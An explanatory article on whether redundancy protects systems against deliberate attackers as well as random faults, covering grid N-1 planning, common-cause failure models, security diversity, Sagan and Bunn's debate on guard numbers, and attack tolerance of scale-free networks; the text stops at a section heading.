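# Whether redundancy protects against an intelligent adversary as well as against random failure

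## How spare capacity protects against independent faults

In engineering, redundancy means having more components or capacity than a task needs, so that the service survives the loss of some of them. A twin-engined airliner can fly on one engine, a data centre keeps the same file on several disks, and a power grid has more lines than it needs on an ordinary day. Engineers usually size this surplus for independent faults, where one failure does not make another more likely.

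Unlike an accident, an adversary can study the system and look for a weakness that all the spares share, or for the few parts the rest depend on. Researchers disagree about how much redundancy protects against such an attack, but both sides start from the same arithmetic, which engineers worked out for accidents.

### Parallel redundancy and k-out-of-n systems

In the simplest arrangement, several components do the same job in parallel, and the system works as long as at least one of them does. If each component fails with probability p over some period and the failures are independent, the probabilities multiply, so all n components fail with probability pⁿ. If p = 0.01, each added component makes total failure 100 times less likely, from 1 in 100 with one component to 1 in 10,000 with two and 1 in a million with three.

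The chance that components A and B both fail is the chance that A fails times the chance that B fails given that A has failed. If failures are independent, B's chance of failing stays at 0.01 whatever happens to A, and the chance that all n components fail is pⁿ. If one failure makes others more likely, pⁿ underestimates the chance that they all fail.

Many systems need more than one working component. A k-out-of-n system has n components and works as long as at least k of them work, so plain parallel redundancy is the 1-out-of-n case. If a cooling system has three pumps, each with a 1% chance of failing, and needs two of them, it fails when exactly two pumps fail, which can happen in three ways (3 × 0.01² × 0.99 = 0.000297), or when all three do (0.000001). The total is about 3 in 10,000, three times the failure probability of a system with two pumps that needs only one. Both systems have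 one spare, but there are three pairs of pumps that could fail together in the first and only one in the second. With ten components, of which nine must work, the failure probability rises to about 4 in 1,000.

### The N-1 criterion

A power grid shares its spare capacity across thousands of components. The usual planning rule is the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to keep working within its limits after losing any one major component. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the law on operating Europe's transmission grids, formally defines it as the rule that the elements still in operation after a loss must accommodate the new situation without breaching limits on voltage, current and stability.

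Suppose a town draws 150 megawatts (MW) through two lines, each rated at 100 MW. Each line normally carries 75 MW. If one fails, the other must carry all 150 MW, which is 50% over its rating. Protection equipment then switches it off to prevent damage, and the town loses power. The grid therefore fails the N-1 criterion even though its lines have a combined rating of 200 MW. To comply, the operator must either limit the load to 100 MW, which leaves half the capacity idle on a normal day, or build a third line, which raises the permissible load to 200 MW. Real lines can tolerate a short overload, and European operators are allowed to rely on this if they have prepared measures to relieve the line in time.

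After a loss, the operator has to make the grid secure again, for example by changing the output of power stations, so that it can survive another loss. The regulation exempts operators from the N-1 criterion while they prepare and carry out these measures. During that time, the grid may not survive another failure. If faults are independent, this risk is small. For example, if a given line fails once a year on average and the operator needs half an hour, the chance of that line failing in that time is about 1 in 17,500.

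Grid engineers call the losses they test for contingencies. European law sorts them into three classes, and the EU's energy regulators' agency gives examples in ACER's *Methodology for coordinating operational security analysis*:

- ordinary: the loss of a single line, transformer, generating unit or similar element;
- exceptional: several simultaneous losses with a common cause, such as two lines on the same tower or two cables in the same trench;
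- out-of-range: several simultaneous losses without a common cause, such as two independent lines.

Operators must plan for ordinary contingencies, except losses too mild to matter. They also plan for an exceptional contingency if some factor makes it more likely or if its consequences would be unacceptable. They do not have to plan for out-of-range contingencies. The likelihood factors ACER lists are location, design, operating conditions, weather or environment, and ageing or generic malfunction. The list leaves out attack, which the regulation covers separately through a confidential security plan that each operator keeps for major physical and cyber threats.

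The classes don't fit deliberate damage well. If the same saboteurs cut two distant lines on the same night, the losses have a common cause on a plain reading, yet the loss of two independent lines is on the out-of-range list. The N-1 criterion, however, applies to a single loss whatever its cause, so a grid that can withstand losing any one line to lightning can also withstand losing any one line to a saboteur.

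North American planners follow a similar scheme. NERC, the continent's grid reliability body, sets it out in *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*, whose stated purpose is a grid that operates reliably through "a wide range of probable Contingencies". If a second line fails after operators have adjusted the system for the loss of the first, the grid must stay stable and the failures must not cascade, though planners may accept cutting off some customers. If the second line fails before operators have adjusted anything, the double loss counts as an "extreme event". Planners must study the extreme events they expect to be most severe and evaluate possible remedies where a simulation shows a cascade, but they do not have to build the grid to survive them. The list of extreme events includes a "successful cyber attack", along with wildfires and hurricanes.

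Spare lines are of no use if the grid collapses before anyone can use them, so the N-1 criterion also relies on two kinds of fast automatic support. One is reserve power. When a large power station drops out, demand exceeds supply and the frequency of the whole grid begins to fall. Continental Europe sizes its fastest reserve to cover a sudden imbalance of at least 3,000 MW. In a large frequency deviation, half of this reserve must arrive within 15 seconds and all of it within 30, and slower reserves then bring the frequency back to normal. No single unit may supply more than 5% of the fast reserve, so the failure of one unit removes little of it. Operators may also hold extra reserve based on a probability calculation, aiming to run short no more than once in 20 years.

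The other support is protection equipment, which disconnects a faulty element before the disturbance spreads. Operators must also install backup protection in case the primary equipment fails to act. Martin Braun, who directs the Fraunhofer institute for energy economics, described the same supports in the German grid in The Insider's *Coordinated attacks on energy infrastructure could cause major regional outages in Germany* (2026): alternative routes, reserves, changes in power station output and automatic protection. Speaking after a series of sabotage attempts on German lines and substations, he added that simultaneous damage to several components is harder for the grid to handle than a single technical fault.

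Losses can accumulate without a saboteur, as they did when mainland Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025. Voltage rose too high, and generators shut down in a cascade. *The SO presents its report* (2025), a summary of findings by the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, attributes the blackout to a series of cumulative events that far exceeded the N-1 criterion. The operator's daily security calculations had assumed that every generating unit would follow the rules on voltage control, but Red Eléctrica says some did not. An expert panel's final report, published by the association of European grid operators (ENTSO-E, 2026), attributes the blackout more broadly to oscillations, gaps in voltage control, differing regulation practices and rapid disconnections. In both accounts, a condition shared by many generators linked losses that N-1 planning treats one at a time.

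### Common-mode failure and the beta factor

A common-mode failure, which many engineers call a "common cause failure", occurs when one cause disables several redundant components at once. O'Connor's *The Danger of Common Cause Failure* opens with the example of Eastern Air Lines Flight 855, bound from Miami to the Bahamas with 172 people aboard. All three of the aircraft's engines failed for lack of oil because their O-ring seals were missing. If each engine had failed independently 1 time in 10,000, the formula pⁿ would have put the chance of losing all three at 1 in a trillion, but that figure didn't apply because the same omission affected every engine.

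The beta-factor model is the simplest way to put such causes into the arithmetic. It splits each component's failures in two. A share β (beta) comes from causes that hit all the components together, and the remaining share, 1 − β, strikes each component independently. The system then fails if the common cause occurs, with probability βp, or if all n components happen to fail separately. Ignoring a tiny overlap, the total is

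βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

If p is again 0.01 and β is 10%, the common cause occurs with probability 0.001, and two components fail separately with probability 0.009², or 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108, more than ten times the probability for independent faults.

| Identical components | All fail, independent faults only | All fail, 10% of failures common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.08 in 1,000 |
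| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0007 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1.00001 in 1,000 |

A third component cuts the failure probability by about 7%, and a fourth does practically nothing, because adding components shrinks the term containing n towards zero but leaves βp unchanged. Reducing β helps much more. With two components, lowering β from 10% to 1% cuts the failure probability to about 2 in 10,000, a fivefold improvement with no extra hardware.

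Harry Jones of NASA's Ames Research Center writes in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (2025) that no amount of redundancy can bring the total failure probability below the probability of a common cause failure. Common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures, and adding more than two or three identical units usually gains little. *Common causes of failure*, from the French engineering reference Techniques de l'Ingénieur, cites the reliability standard ISO 12489 for the point that pⁿ is mathematically correct, but in practice adding equipment cannot lower the risk indefinitely. In an example from *The Beta Factor Method*, by the software vendor ReliaSoft, the probability that two redundant disks fail within a year is 0.0016 when the model includes common causes and 0.0003 when it does not.

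In the two-component example, common causes account for only a tenth of component failures but over 90% of the probability of system failure (0.001 out of 0.00108), because redundancy keeps most other component failures from causing system failure. Their share is smaller but still substantial in field data. O'Connor cites studies in which common causes contributed between 20% and 80% of the unavailability of reactor safety systems.

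Common causes of failure can arise during specification, design, manufacture, operation and maintenance. Jones's remedies are physical separation and shielding; avoiding shared control, power or location; and diversity, which means deliberate differences between the redundant components. The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a common cause disables either every component or none. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* also describes more elaborate models, such as the binomial failure rate model, in which a shock may disable only some of the components. All of these models need an estimate of how often shared causes occur, which engineers base on past failures or on their judgement of the design.

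### What an adaptive attacker changes

An adaptive attacker studies the defences and chooses targets and methods accordingly. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) separates probabilistic uncertainty, which comes from chance, from strategic uncertainty, which comes from an adversary. *State Estimation and Contingency Analysis of the Power Grid in a Cyber-Adversarial Environment*, a set of lecture slides by Berthier, Bobba and colleagues, describes the opponent in an accident as nature, whose future actions engineers can predict in terms of probability. Human attackers, however, can learn of the prediction and use it.

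Timing is the clearest example. If a backup generator is down for maintenance three days a year, a random fault in the main supply will coincide with the maintenance less than 1% of the time. An attacker who knows the dates can make the two coincide every time. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe an attacker who strikes only on a day when the chance of success has reached some threshold. The average success rate then depends on the attacker's patience, which the defender's formula does not include. The half hour in which a grid operator is restoring N-1 security is a similar opening, which an attacker can create by causing the first failure.

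An attacker can also choose where the failure happens. Lightning strikes substations regardless of their importance, but an attacker may look for the most important one, and may also take the defender's priorities into account. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who has seen the ranking skips the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they may not work, and carries out the third. The top two attacks now have a probability of zero. A different attacker, unsure what will succeed, might copy whatever the defender's analysis rates most likely to work. The experts would be wrong in the first case and right in the second, though equally competent in both, because an attacker, unlike an earthquake, can react to their forecast.

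A grid with 1,000 lines has 1,000 possible single-line losses, but Berthier and colleagues count 499,500 possible pairs, and there are over 166 million triples. Grid computers re-estimate the system's state every couple of minutes and test a list of contingencies against it, so the list has to be short. Leaving most pairs off the list is reasonable when faults are independent, because any particular pair is so unlikely to fail together. An attacker, however, looks for a pair whose loss would do great damage, regardless of how rarely the two lines fail together by accident.

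The probability that B fails given that A has failed was 0.01 with independent faults and about 0.11 when a tenth of failures were common to both. Failure records can't provide this probability for an adaptive attacker, because it depends on how much more work the attacker needs to defeat the second component after defeating the first. It can be close to 1 if the same method works on both, and far lower if each needs its own preparation, access and luck.

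## The case against: attackers look for the weakness that all the spares share

Many people who work in computer security doubt that spare copies protect a system against deliberate attack. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, describe the main objection, which is that anyone who can defeat a defence can defeat a second copy of it just as easily. Most of the work in an attack is finding a flaw and a way to exploit it. Once an attacker has a method that works on one server, using it on nine identical ones takes little extra effort, even though the defender has paid for all ten.

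In some attacks, extra copies even help the attacker. If breaking into any one server is enough to corrupt the whole set, the servers form a series system, which fails as soon as one part does. An attacker with an independent 1% chance of breaking into each server has a 9.6% chance of corrupting a set of ten.

Littlewood and Strigini, reliability researchers at City University in London, accept that shared weaknesses limit redundancy but don't think they make it useless. They use an equation from reliability theory to work out how much protection remains.

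### The covariance equation

Take two components, A and B, that face the same events. In Littlewood and Strigini's example they are intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for signs of a break-in, and each event is an attack that either detector may miss. Let P(x) be the probability that the next event is x, a(x) the chance that A fails when x happens, and b(x) the same for B. Suppose also that engineers have isolated the two so well that, for any given event, a failure of one has no effect on the other. The chance that both fail on event x is then a(x) × b(x), and the chance that both fail on the next event is the average of this product over all possible events:

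P(both fail) = Σ P(x) a(x) b(x)

To compare this with the simple multiplication of failure rates, write a(x) as A's average failure rate plus a deviation, which is positive for events that A handles badly and negative for those it handles well. Do the same for b(x) and multiply out. The terms that contain only one deviation vanish, because deviations from an average cancel. Two terms remain:

P(both fail) = (A's average × B's average) + covariance

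The covariance is the average of A's deviation times B's deviation. It is positive if the two components tend to be weak against the same events, negative if each tends to be strong where the other is weak, and zero if there is neither tendency. Isolating the components doesn't make it zero, since both can still be weak against the same events.

Identical copies of a program are the extreme case. A design fault makes a program fail every time on certain inputs and never on others, so a(x), the probability that it fails on input x, is always 1 or 0. A copy has the same a(x) for every input, and since 1 × 1 = 1 and 0 × 0 = 0, the pair fails exactly as often as one program alone. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, note that replicating a component also replicates its design faults.

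The same review gives a small example in which separate teams write programs for the same task. There are five possible inputs, and one of them, which every program handles, arrives 99% of the time. The other four are rare, and each causes between 10% and 70% of the programs that teams might write to fail. A program picked at random fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two such programs would fail together about once in 30,000 inputs, but they fail together 0.37% of the time, over 100 times as often. When one program fails, the input must be one of the rare ones, so the chance that the other program fails too rises from 0.58% to about 64%.

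### From the average to the maximum

P(x) is how often each event occurs. When events arrive by chance, a very rare event adds little to the sum, even if a(x) × b(x) is large. An attacker chooses the event, so if they are fully informed, their chance of success is the largest value of a(x) × b(x) among the events they can bring about, however rare that event is in ordinary use. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so this attacker does at least as well as chance and usually much better. In the five-input example, sending the hardest input defeats two randomly chosen programs 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), compared with 0.37% for inputs that arrive by chance.

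Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely events, and components A and B each either always or never fail on a given event. A fails on ten events and B fails on ten, with one event in common. Each component has a failure rate of 1 in 100, so if their failures were independent, both would fail 1 time in 10,000. With random events, both actually fail 1 time in 1,000 because of the shared event. The difference, 0.0009, is the covariance of their failures. An attacker who has found the shared event and can cause it will make both components fail every time.

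Now suppose engineers repair every fault except the shared one. Tests of A or B alone would show a tenfold improvement, from 1 failure in 100 events to 1 in 1,000. But both components still fail together on 1 event in 1,000, and the attacker still succeeds every time. If the engineers instead repair only the shared fault, each component still fails on 9 events in 1,000, barely better than before, but the attacker now needs two events, one for each component, to defeat both.

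A good accident record is also weak evidence of safety against attack. If the list had a million events and still only one that defeated both components, accidents would defeat both once in a million events, but the informed attacker would succeed as often as before.

Littlewood and Strigini recognise that attackers control the mix of attacks, and they urge testers to report how well a detector does against each type instead of giving one average. The two detectors with the lowest average miss rates can make a poor pair. Suppose 90% of attacks are of a common type and 10% are of a rare type. Detectors A and B each miss 1% of the common type and 60% of the rare type, or 7% of all attacks. Detector C misses 60% of the common type and 1% of the rare type, or 54% of all attacks. If misses are independent within each type, A and B together miss 3.6% of attacks, but an attacker who switches to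 the rare type gets past both 36% of the time. A and C together miss only 0.6% of either type, so the attacker gains nothing by switching.

### What the attacker has to find

The attacker with a 100% success rate knows which event defeats both components. In the example with 1,000 events, an attacker who knows nothing and gets one attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the same as a random failure. An attacker who knows A's ten weaknesses but nothing about B has a 1 in 10 chance of picking the one they share. More attempts also help. An attacker who can buy both components and test them in private can try all 1,000 events before anyone notices. Making 50 attempts against the live system would give a 5% chance of success and might well raise the alarm.

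Littlewood and Strigini defend the use of probability in security because the attacker is uncertain about the system, and the owner is uncertain about what the attacker knows and when the next attack will succeed. They compare the objection that attacks are deliberate with an older one about software. Nobody could predict when the conditions that trigger a bug would arise, but some engineers had argued that probability did not apply to software because a bug causes the same failure whenever those conditions recur. For one-off events like a new kind of break-in, they treat a probability as a strength of belief, not as a frequency in past records.

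They concede that intruders who discover a hole may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it, so the time before the first successful intrusion needs a different model from the time after. They also concede that the quality of the numbers varies with the attacker. Vandalism by large crowds leaves plenty of data, but extrapolating from past cases to a one-off attack by a hostile government is close to impossible.

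Brown and Cox show why that second problem is hard to avoid. In their example, an attacker chooses between a plan with a 60% chance of working and another with a 30% chance. An attacker who can't learn more always picks the stronger plan. An attacker who can find out in advance whether the stronger plan will work uses it 60% of the time and the weaker one 40%. If the attacker can check both plans and prefers the weaker one when both would work, the figures are 42% for the stronger plan, 30% for the weaker one and 28% for no attack. The defences are the same in all three cases, but the probability of each attack changes with what research the attacker can do, which the defender may not know.

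Whether to use the average or the maximum therefore depends on how freely the attacker can search. The maximum is the better guide if the attacker can get the same equipment and experiment on it for as long as they like. The maximum is too pessimistic for an attacker who gets a few attempts at a system they have never seen, but the average is too optimistic if that attacker knows even a little about where to look.

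### Sagan's stronger claim

Extra servers do harm when a break-in at any one of them corrupts the whole set. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that extra guards could also make nuclear facilities less secure, through common-mode errors, shirking or overcompensation. The United States had rushed to deploy more guards at its nuclear facilities after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and experts had urged Congress to add still more.

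**Common-mode errors.** In the beta-factor model, the risk from common causes stays the same as engineers add components. Sagan considers a worse case, in which each new component can itself cause the common failure. An extra aircraft engine can keep the plane flying if the others stop, but it can also explode and bring the plane down. In a passage that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces, he assumes that 40% of engine failures disable all the other engines. If each engine fails with probability p, the chance of losing all n engines is

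1 − (1 − 0.4p)ⁿ + (0.6p)ⁿ

The first part, 1 − (1 − 0.4p)ⁿ, is the chance that at least one engine fails catastrophically, and it grows with every added engine. The last term is the chance that all the engines fail separately, and it shrinks. With p = 0.01, the chance of disaster is 1% with one engine, 0.8% with two, 1.2% with three and 1.6% with four, so two engines are safest and three are worse than one. Sagan says Boeing used this kind of analysis when it decided to put two engines on the 777.

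With guards, the equivalent of the exploding engine is an insider who works for the attackers. If each guard has a 1% chance of being one, the chance of at least one insider is about 5% with five guards and 18% with twenty. Attackers can improve these odds by approaching the guard they think most likely to cooperate, so the most corruptible guard matters more than the average one. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* describes how Sikh bodyguards stayed in Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's security unit after her violent crackdown on Sikh separatists in 1984. Two of the bodyguards killed her that October. The guide warns that organisations proud of their carefully screened staff may assume insiders are a problem only for others.

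Even without treachery, an added safeguard can create a new way to fail. The weapons analyst Geoff Forden retells a case from Sagan's earlier work in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009), a post on Arms Control Wonk. The US Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 bomber circling above its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If the radar went silent, the crew could check whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or communications had broken down. The bomber crashed about seven miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, the United States might have responded to a nuclear attack that had not happened.

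**Shirking.** Unlike engines, guards know about each other and may relax because they expect a colleague to notice any trouble. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* tested this with people who watched an automated system for failures. Participants who shared the job, and did not expect feedback on their own performance, made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even their combined results were no better than those of one person. When participants expected individual feedback, they worked about as hard as people on their own, and two monitors outperformed one. The experiment supports Sagan on shirking but also points to a simple remedy, which is to have monitors expect feedback on their own performance.

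Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, worked out when shirking makes a larger team less reliable. Each member weighs the effort of staying alert against a punishment that everyone receives if the team misses an error. Adding a member always makes the others less careful. Whether the team gets worse depends on how quickly the effort falls as people relax. If a small lapse saves a lot of effort, people relax only a little and the larger team is still safer.

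Suppose the effort of vigilance is proportional to 1/m − 1, where m is the chance that a person misses an error, and that someone working alone misses 10% of errors. With a colleague, each person's miss rate rises to about 22%, and the pair misses 4.6%, which is better than 10% but much worse than the 1% they would miss if neither relaxed. Under other assumptions about effort, the larger team misses more errors than the smaller one.

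People who feel protected may overcompensate by taking more risks. Sagan cites research in which child-proof caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings because parents left the bottles out. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after two rubber O-rings failed in a joint of its booster rocket. The night before the launch, four senior managers at Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, supported a postponement because of the cold. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that there was a second ring behind the first. The cold made both rings less resilient, so the backup failed for the same reason as the primary.

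Many people instead blame the decision on pressure to launch on schedule, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that the engineers and managers were following rules that had gradually come to allow such risks. No one at Thiokol faced an attacker, either. The example shows how a backup can encourage a dangerous decision, but not how often this happens at guarded sites.

Norman (2004) notes in *With safety and security, more can be less* that conscientious employees will defeat security that slows down their work, for instance by propping open a locked door with a waste basket. This problem matters more when there is an adversary.

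### Bunn's reply

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, agreed that guards are not independent components, and *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) added to Sagan's list. A site that expands its guard force in a hurry may overwork its existing staff, hold down pay or weaken background checks, which would make an insider more likely. Interviews with guards suggested that some American nuclear plants had these problems after 2001. But Bunn pointed out that Sagan had shown only that extra guards might reduce security, and that the size of the effect depended on numbers nobody had measured.

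Sagan's shirking model starts with a lone guard who is 75% effective and subtracts 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness each time another joins. At six guards, each one's effectiveness reaches zero. Bunn kept the starting point but multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85, or by 0.95, for each addition. If one alert guard is enough to stop an attack, a force of n guards who are each effective with probability e succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, which gives these results:

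| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | over 99% |
| 15 | 0% | 70% | over 99% |

According to Institutional Investor's *Fail safe operations failing to be safe*, the 75% and 15% come from research on witnesses to crimes. A lone witness calls the police 75% of the time, and each additional witness lowers any individual's likelihood of calling by 15%. This could mean subtracting 15 percentage points each time, which produces a collapse at six guards, or multiplying by 0.85, which produces a gentle decline from a peak at five. Bunn thinks multiplication is more plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, which suggests that experienced managers don't expect a collapse at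 six. Those managers could be wrong, however.

Using a multiplier delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. Bunn's chart stops at 15 guards, but with the 0.85 multiplier the same formula gives only 18% at 30. With 0.95, the decline becomes serious only in far larger forces. The result depends on how fast individual effort falls as the force grows, and witnesses to street crime are a poor guide to armed guards who train together and have assigned posts.

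However, adding guards may also make each one more effective. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run if terrorists attacked, because they were hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might persuade them to stay and fight. Bunn illustrates this with a model in which a lone guard is 10% effective, and each guard's effectiveness grows by a fifth with every guard added, up to a total of ten. In a force of nine, each guard is 43% effective, which makes the whole force almost 100% effective.

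A larger force can also cope better with an insider. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the fight becomes four against four. With twenty guards, it becomes nineteen against four. More staff also allow two people to be present wherever a single insider could cause a catastrophe, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards use three. These measures weaken Sagan's comparison with aircraft engines, because one disloyal guard need not defeat a large force the way one exploding engine can destroy a whole aircraft.

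Bunn also questioned whether a single percentage can describe a guard force's effectiveness. A force that reliably beats three attackers may lose to ten, so extra guards can be worthwhile even if they add almost nothing against the smaller group. American regulators therefore specify a "design basis threat", the number and capabilities of attackers that a site must be able to defeat. Mock attackers test the defences with equipment similar to laser tag. Bunn proposed using such exercises to measure how performance changes with the size of the guard force. The exercises would probably understate shirking, because guards know when they are being tested.

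### Ghaffarzadegan's simulation

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) uses a computer simulation to examine Sagan's three mechanisms, because there is little data on real guards. The results supported two of them. Common-mode error made security fall as managers hired more guards, while shirking wasted guards and made the common-mode problem worse. Overcompensation did not cause security to decline by itself.

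The equations in Ghaffarzadegan's conference version show where these results come from. The simulated organisation starts with eight guards and needs ten. Managers hire more whenever they perceive a shortfall in security, but they perceive changes several months late. When the model includes none of Sagan's mechanisms, the hiring brings security up to its target.

To represent the insider threat, the model assumes that managers can supervise only ten guards. Beyond that number, infiltration becomes much easier, and each guard's chance of being an infiltrator rises from 0.05% with ten guards to 1% with twelve. The expected number of infiltrators among twelve guards is only 0.12, but after a delay this more than doubles the attackers' strength and raises the number of guards needed from 10 to 22. Managers see security falling and hire more guards, which makes infiltration still easier, and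 this continues until the budget runs out. The decline therefore depends heavily on the assumptions that supervision does not keep pace with hiring and that even a small chance of an infiltrator greatly helps the attackers.

Shirking has a milder effect because individual effort never falls to zero. When the force is 20% larger than necessary, each guard is 70% effective, so twelve guards do the work of 8.4. At twice the necessary size, each is 55% effective, so twenty guards do the work of eleven. Hiring enough extra guards makes up for the shirking, but at great expense. Ghaffarzadegan notes that other formulas give the same overall pattern as long as effort levels off above zero, which Sagan's subtractive model does not assume.

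In the overcompensation runs, managers open more risky facilities when they feel secure and cut back when they perceive a threat. These cutbacks keep security near its target and reduce the effect of infiltrators. But over a longer period, the organisation keeps expanding until it has little margin left. Starting with weaker attackers only delays the decline, because managers respond to the extra safety by taking on more to protect.

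Ghaffarzadegan then let the capacity to supervise guards grow with the number of guards. In this version of the full model, security rose to its target and stayed close to it.

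## The case from network science: removing hubs breaks networks that survive random failure

If most components depend on a few, an attacker can target those few instead of looking for a flaw that all the components share. Redundancy in a network mostly means having alternative routes, so that when one connection fails, traffic or power takes another. If many of those routes pass through the same few points, an attacker can cut them all there, whereas random failures will usually happen elsewhere.

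Network science represents a system as nodes, such as routers, substations or web pages, and the links between them. A hub is a node with far more links than most others. Much of the argument about hubs and attackers goes back to one computer experiment from 2000.

### The experiment of 2000

Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, compared two networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, an average of four links per node. Both had about twice the minimum of 9,999 links needed to join that many nodes. The networks differed only in how evenly the links were spread among the nodes.

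In the homogeneous network, every pair of nodes had the same small chance of a link, so most nodes had close to four links. The other network grew one node at a time, and each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. As a result, most nodes had only a few links, while a small number became hubs. Physicists call such networks "scale-free". The share of nodes with k links falls in proportion to k^−γ, where γ (gamma) is usually between 2 and 3, so nodes with hundreds of links are rare but do occur. In small versions of the two networks, with 130 nodes each, the five best-connected nodes had direct links to 27% of the nodes in the homogeneous network and to more than 60% in the scale-free one.

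The researchers then simulated accidents by removing nodes, along with their links, at random. To simulate an informed attacker, they removed nodes in order, starting with the best-connected. They measured the average length of the shortest route between two nodes and the size of the largest cluster of nodes that could still reach one another.

In the scale-free network, removing 5% of the nodes at random did not change the average route length. Most nodes in this network have few links and carry few routes, so a random failure usually has little effect. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled the average route length. In the homogeneous network, routes grew gradually longer as nodes were removed, and random and targeted removal had similar effects at these small losses.

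After the scale-free network lost 18% of its nodes at random, about 8,000 of the 8,200 remaining nodes were still in one cluster, and no piece larger than five nodes had broken away. Removing the most connected 18% instead broke the network into many small fragments.

Albert and colleagues repeated the test on a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes and 12,200 links. Removing 2.5% of the nodes at random did not change the average route length, but removing the most connected 2.5% more than tripled it, and the network fell apart when about 3% were removed this way. For comparison, they put the ordinary failure rate of Internet routers at 0.33%. A map of 325,729 web pages fell apart after losing the 6.7% of pages with the most outgoing links. They concluded that such networks' tolerance of errors comes with vulnerability to attack.

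### When a network falls apart

Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2000), in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, worked out how many random failures a network can take before its largest cluster disintegrates, a point physicists call the percolation threshold.

To see where it comes from, follow a link from one node of a large cluster to a neighbour. The cluster keeps growing if such a neighbour has, on average, more than one further link to a surviving node. The neighbour is not a typical node, because a node with ten links is ten times as likely to be at the end of a given link as a node with one. Weighted in this way, the average number of links is

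K = (mean squared number of links) / (mean number of links)

One of these is the link that led to the neighbour, so K − 1 lead onwards. If random failures have removed a fraction f of the nodes, each onward link reaches a survivor with probability 1 − f. The cluster therefore survives as long as (1 − f)(K − 1) is greater than 1, and the network falls apart when f reaches

1 − 1/(K − 1)

The derivation assumes that the links run at random, apart from the number each node has, and that short loops are rare.

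In a homogeneous random network, K is the mean number of links plus one. With four links per node, K is 5 and the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. This conflicts with the experiment of 2000, which put the breaking point of the homogeneous network at 28%. The lower figure can't be right for random failure, because with 28% of the nodes gone the survivors still have 2.9 links each on average, and a random network keeps a large cluster as long as that average is above one. *Nature*, which had published the paper, printed an *Erratum* in January 2001. *Statistical Mechanics of Complex Networks* (2002), a review by two of the same researchers, Albert and Barabási, derives the formula that gives 75%. It also reports that attack breaks both kinds of network sooner than random failure does, and breaks the scale-free one first.

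The same reasoning extends to attacks if we count only the onward links of nodes that the attacker has spared. For the homogeneous network, it gives a breaking point of about 36% if the attacker removes the best-connected nodes first, less than half the 75% for random failure. For a scale-free network like the one in the experiment, it gives about 17%, close to the 18% that the researchers observed. The paper's claim that scale-free networks are vulnerable to attack is better supported than its claim that only they tolerate errors, which goes too far because a homogeneous network can also lose most of its nodes at random before it falls apart.

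#### Why hubs help against accidents and not against attack

Suppose that 9,900 nodes have two links each and 100 hubs have 202 each. The network again has 20,000 links and a mean of four per node. But squaring gives the hubs much more weight, so the mean squared number of links is 412. K is therefore 103, and the threshold for random failure is 1 − 1/102, or 99%. The threshold is this high because a few surviving hubs can hold a cluster together.

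The 100 hubs make up 1% of the nodes but have just over half of all link ends, so removing them also removes about three-quarters of the links. The roughly 4,900 links left are too few to connect the other 9,900 nodes in any arrangement. The average remaining node is in a chain of about three nodes.

In a scale-free network, the largest hub grows with the network, and K grows with the largest hub. Researchers reported a γ of roughly 2.5 for the Internet. With that value and at least one link per node, the formulas in Albert and Barabási's review imply that the largest hub in a network of 1,000 nodes has about 100 links, which makes K about 10 and the threshold 89%. In a network of a million nodes, the largest hub has about 10,000 links, K is about 100 and the threshold is 99%. If γ is below 3, the threshold approaches 100% as the network grows, which is why Cohen and colleagues concluded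 that the Internet would not disintegrate under random breakdowns.

A year later, the same team found in *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2001) that scale-free networks are highly sensitive to sabotage that removes a small fraction of their nodes, whatever the value of γ. The attack removes the largest hubs, which lowers K, and also strips links from the nodes that remain. In the example with a million nodes, removing the top 1% leaves no node with more than about 22 links, cuts K from 100 to less than 5 and takes away about a fifth of the remaining nodes' links. Their equation predicts that the network breaks apart once the top 5.6% of nodes are removed.

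*Comment on "Breakdown of the Internet under Intentional Attack"* pointed out that even this calculation seriously overestimates resistance to attack, because it treats a node's number of links as a continuous quantity when it can only be a whole number. With whole numbers, the breaking point in this example drops from 5.6% to 1.8%.

#### What the threshold leaves out

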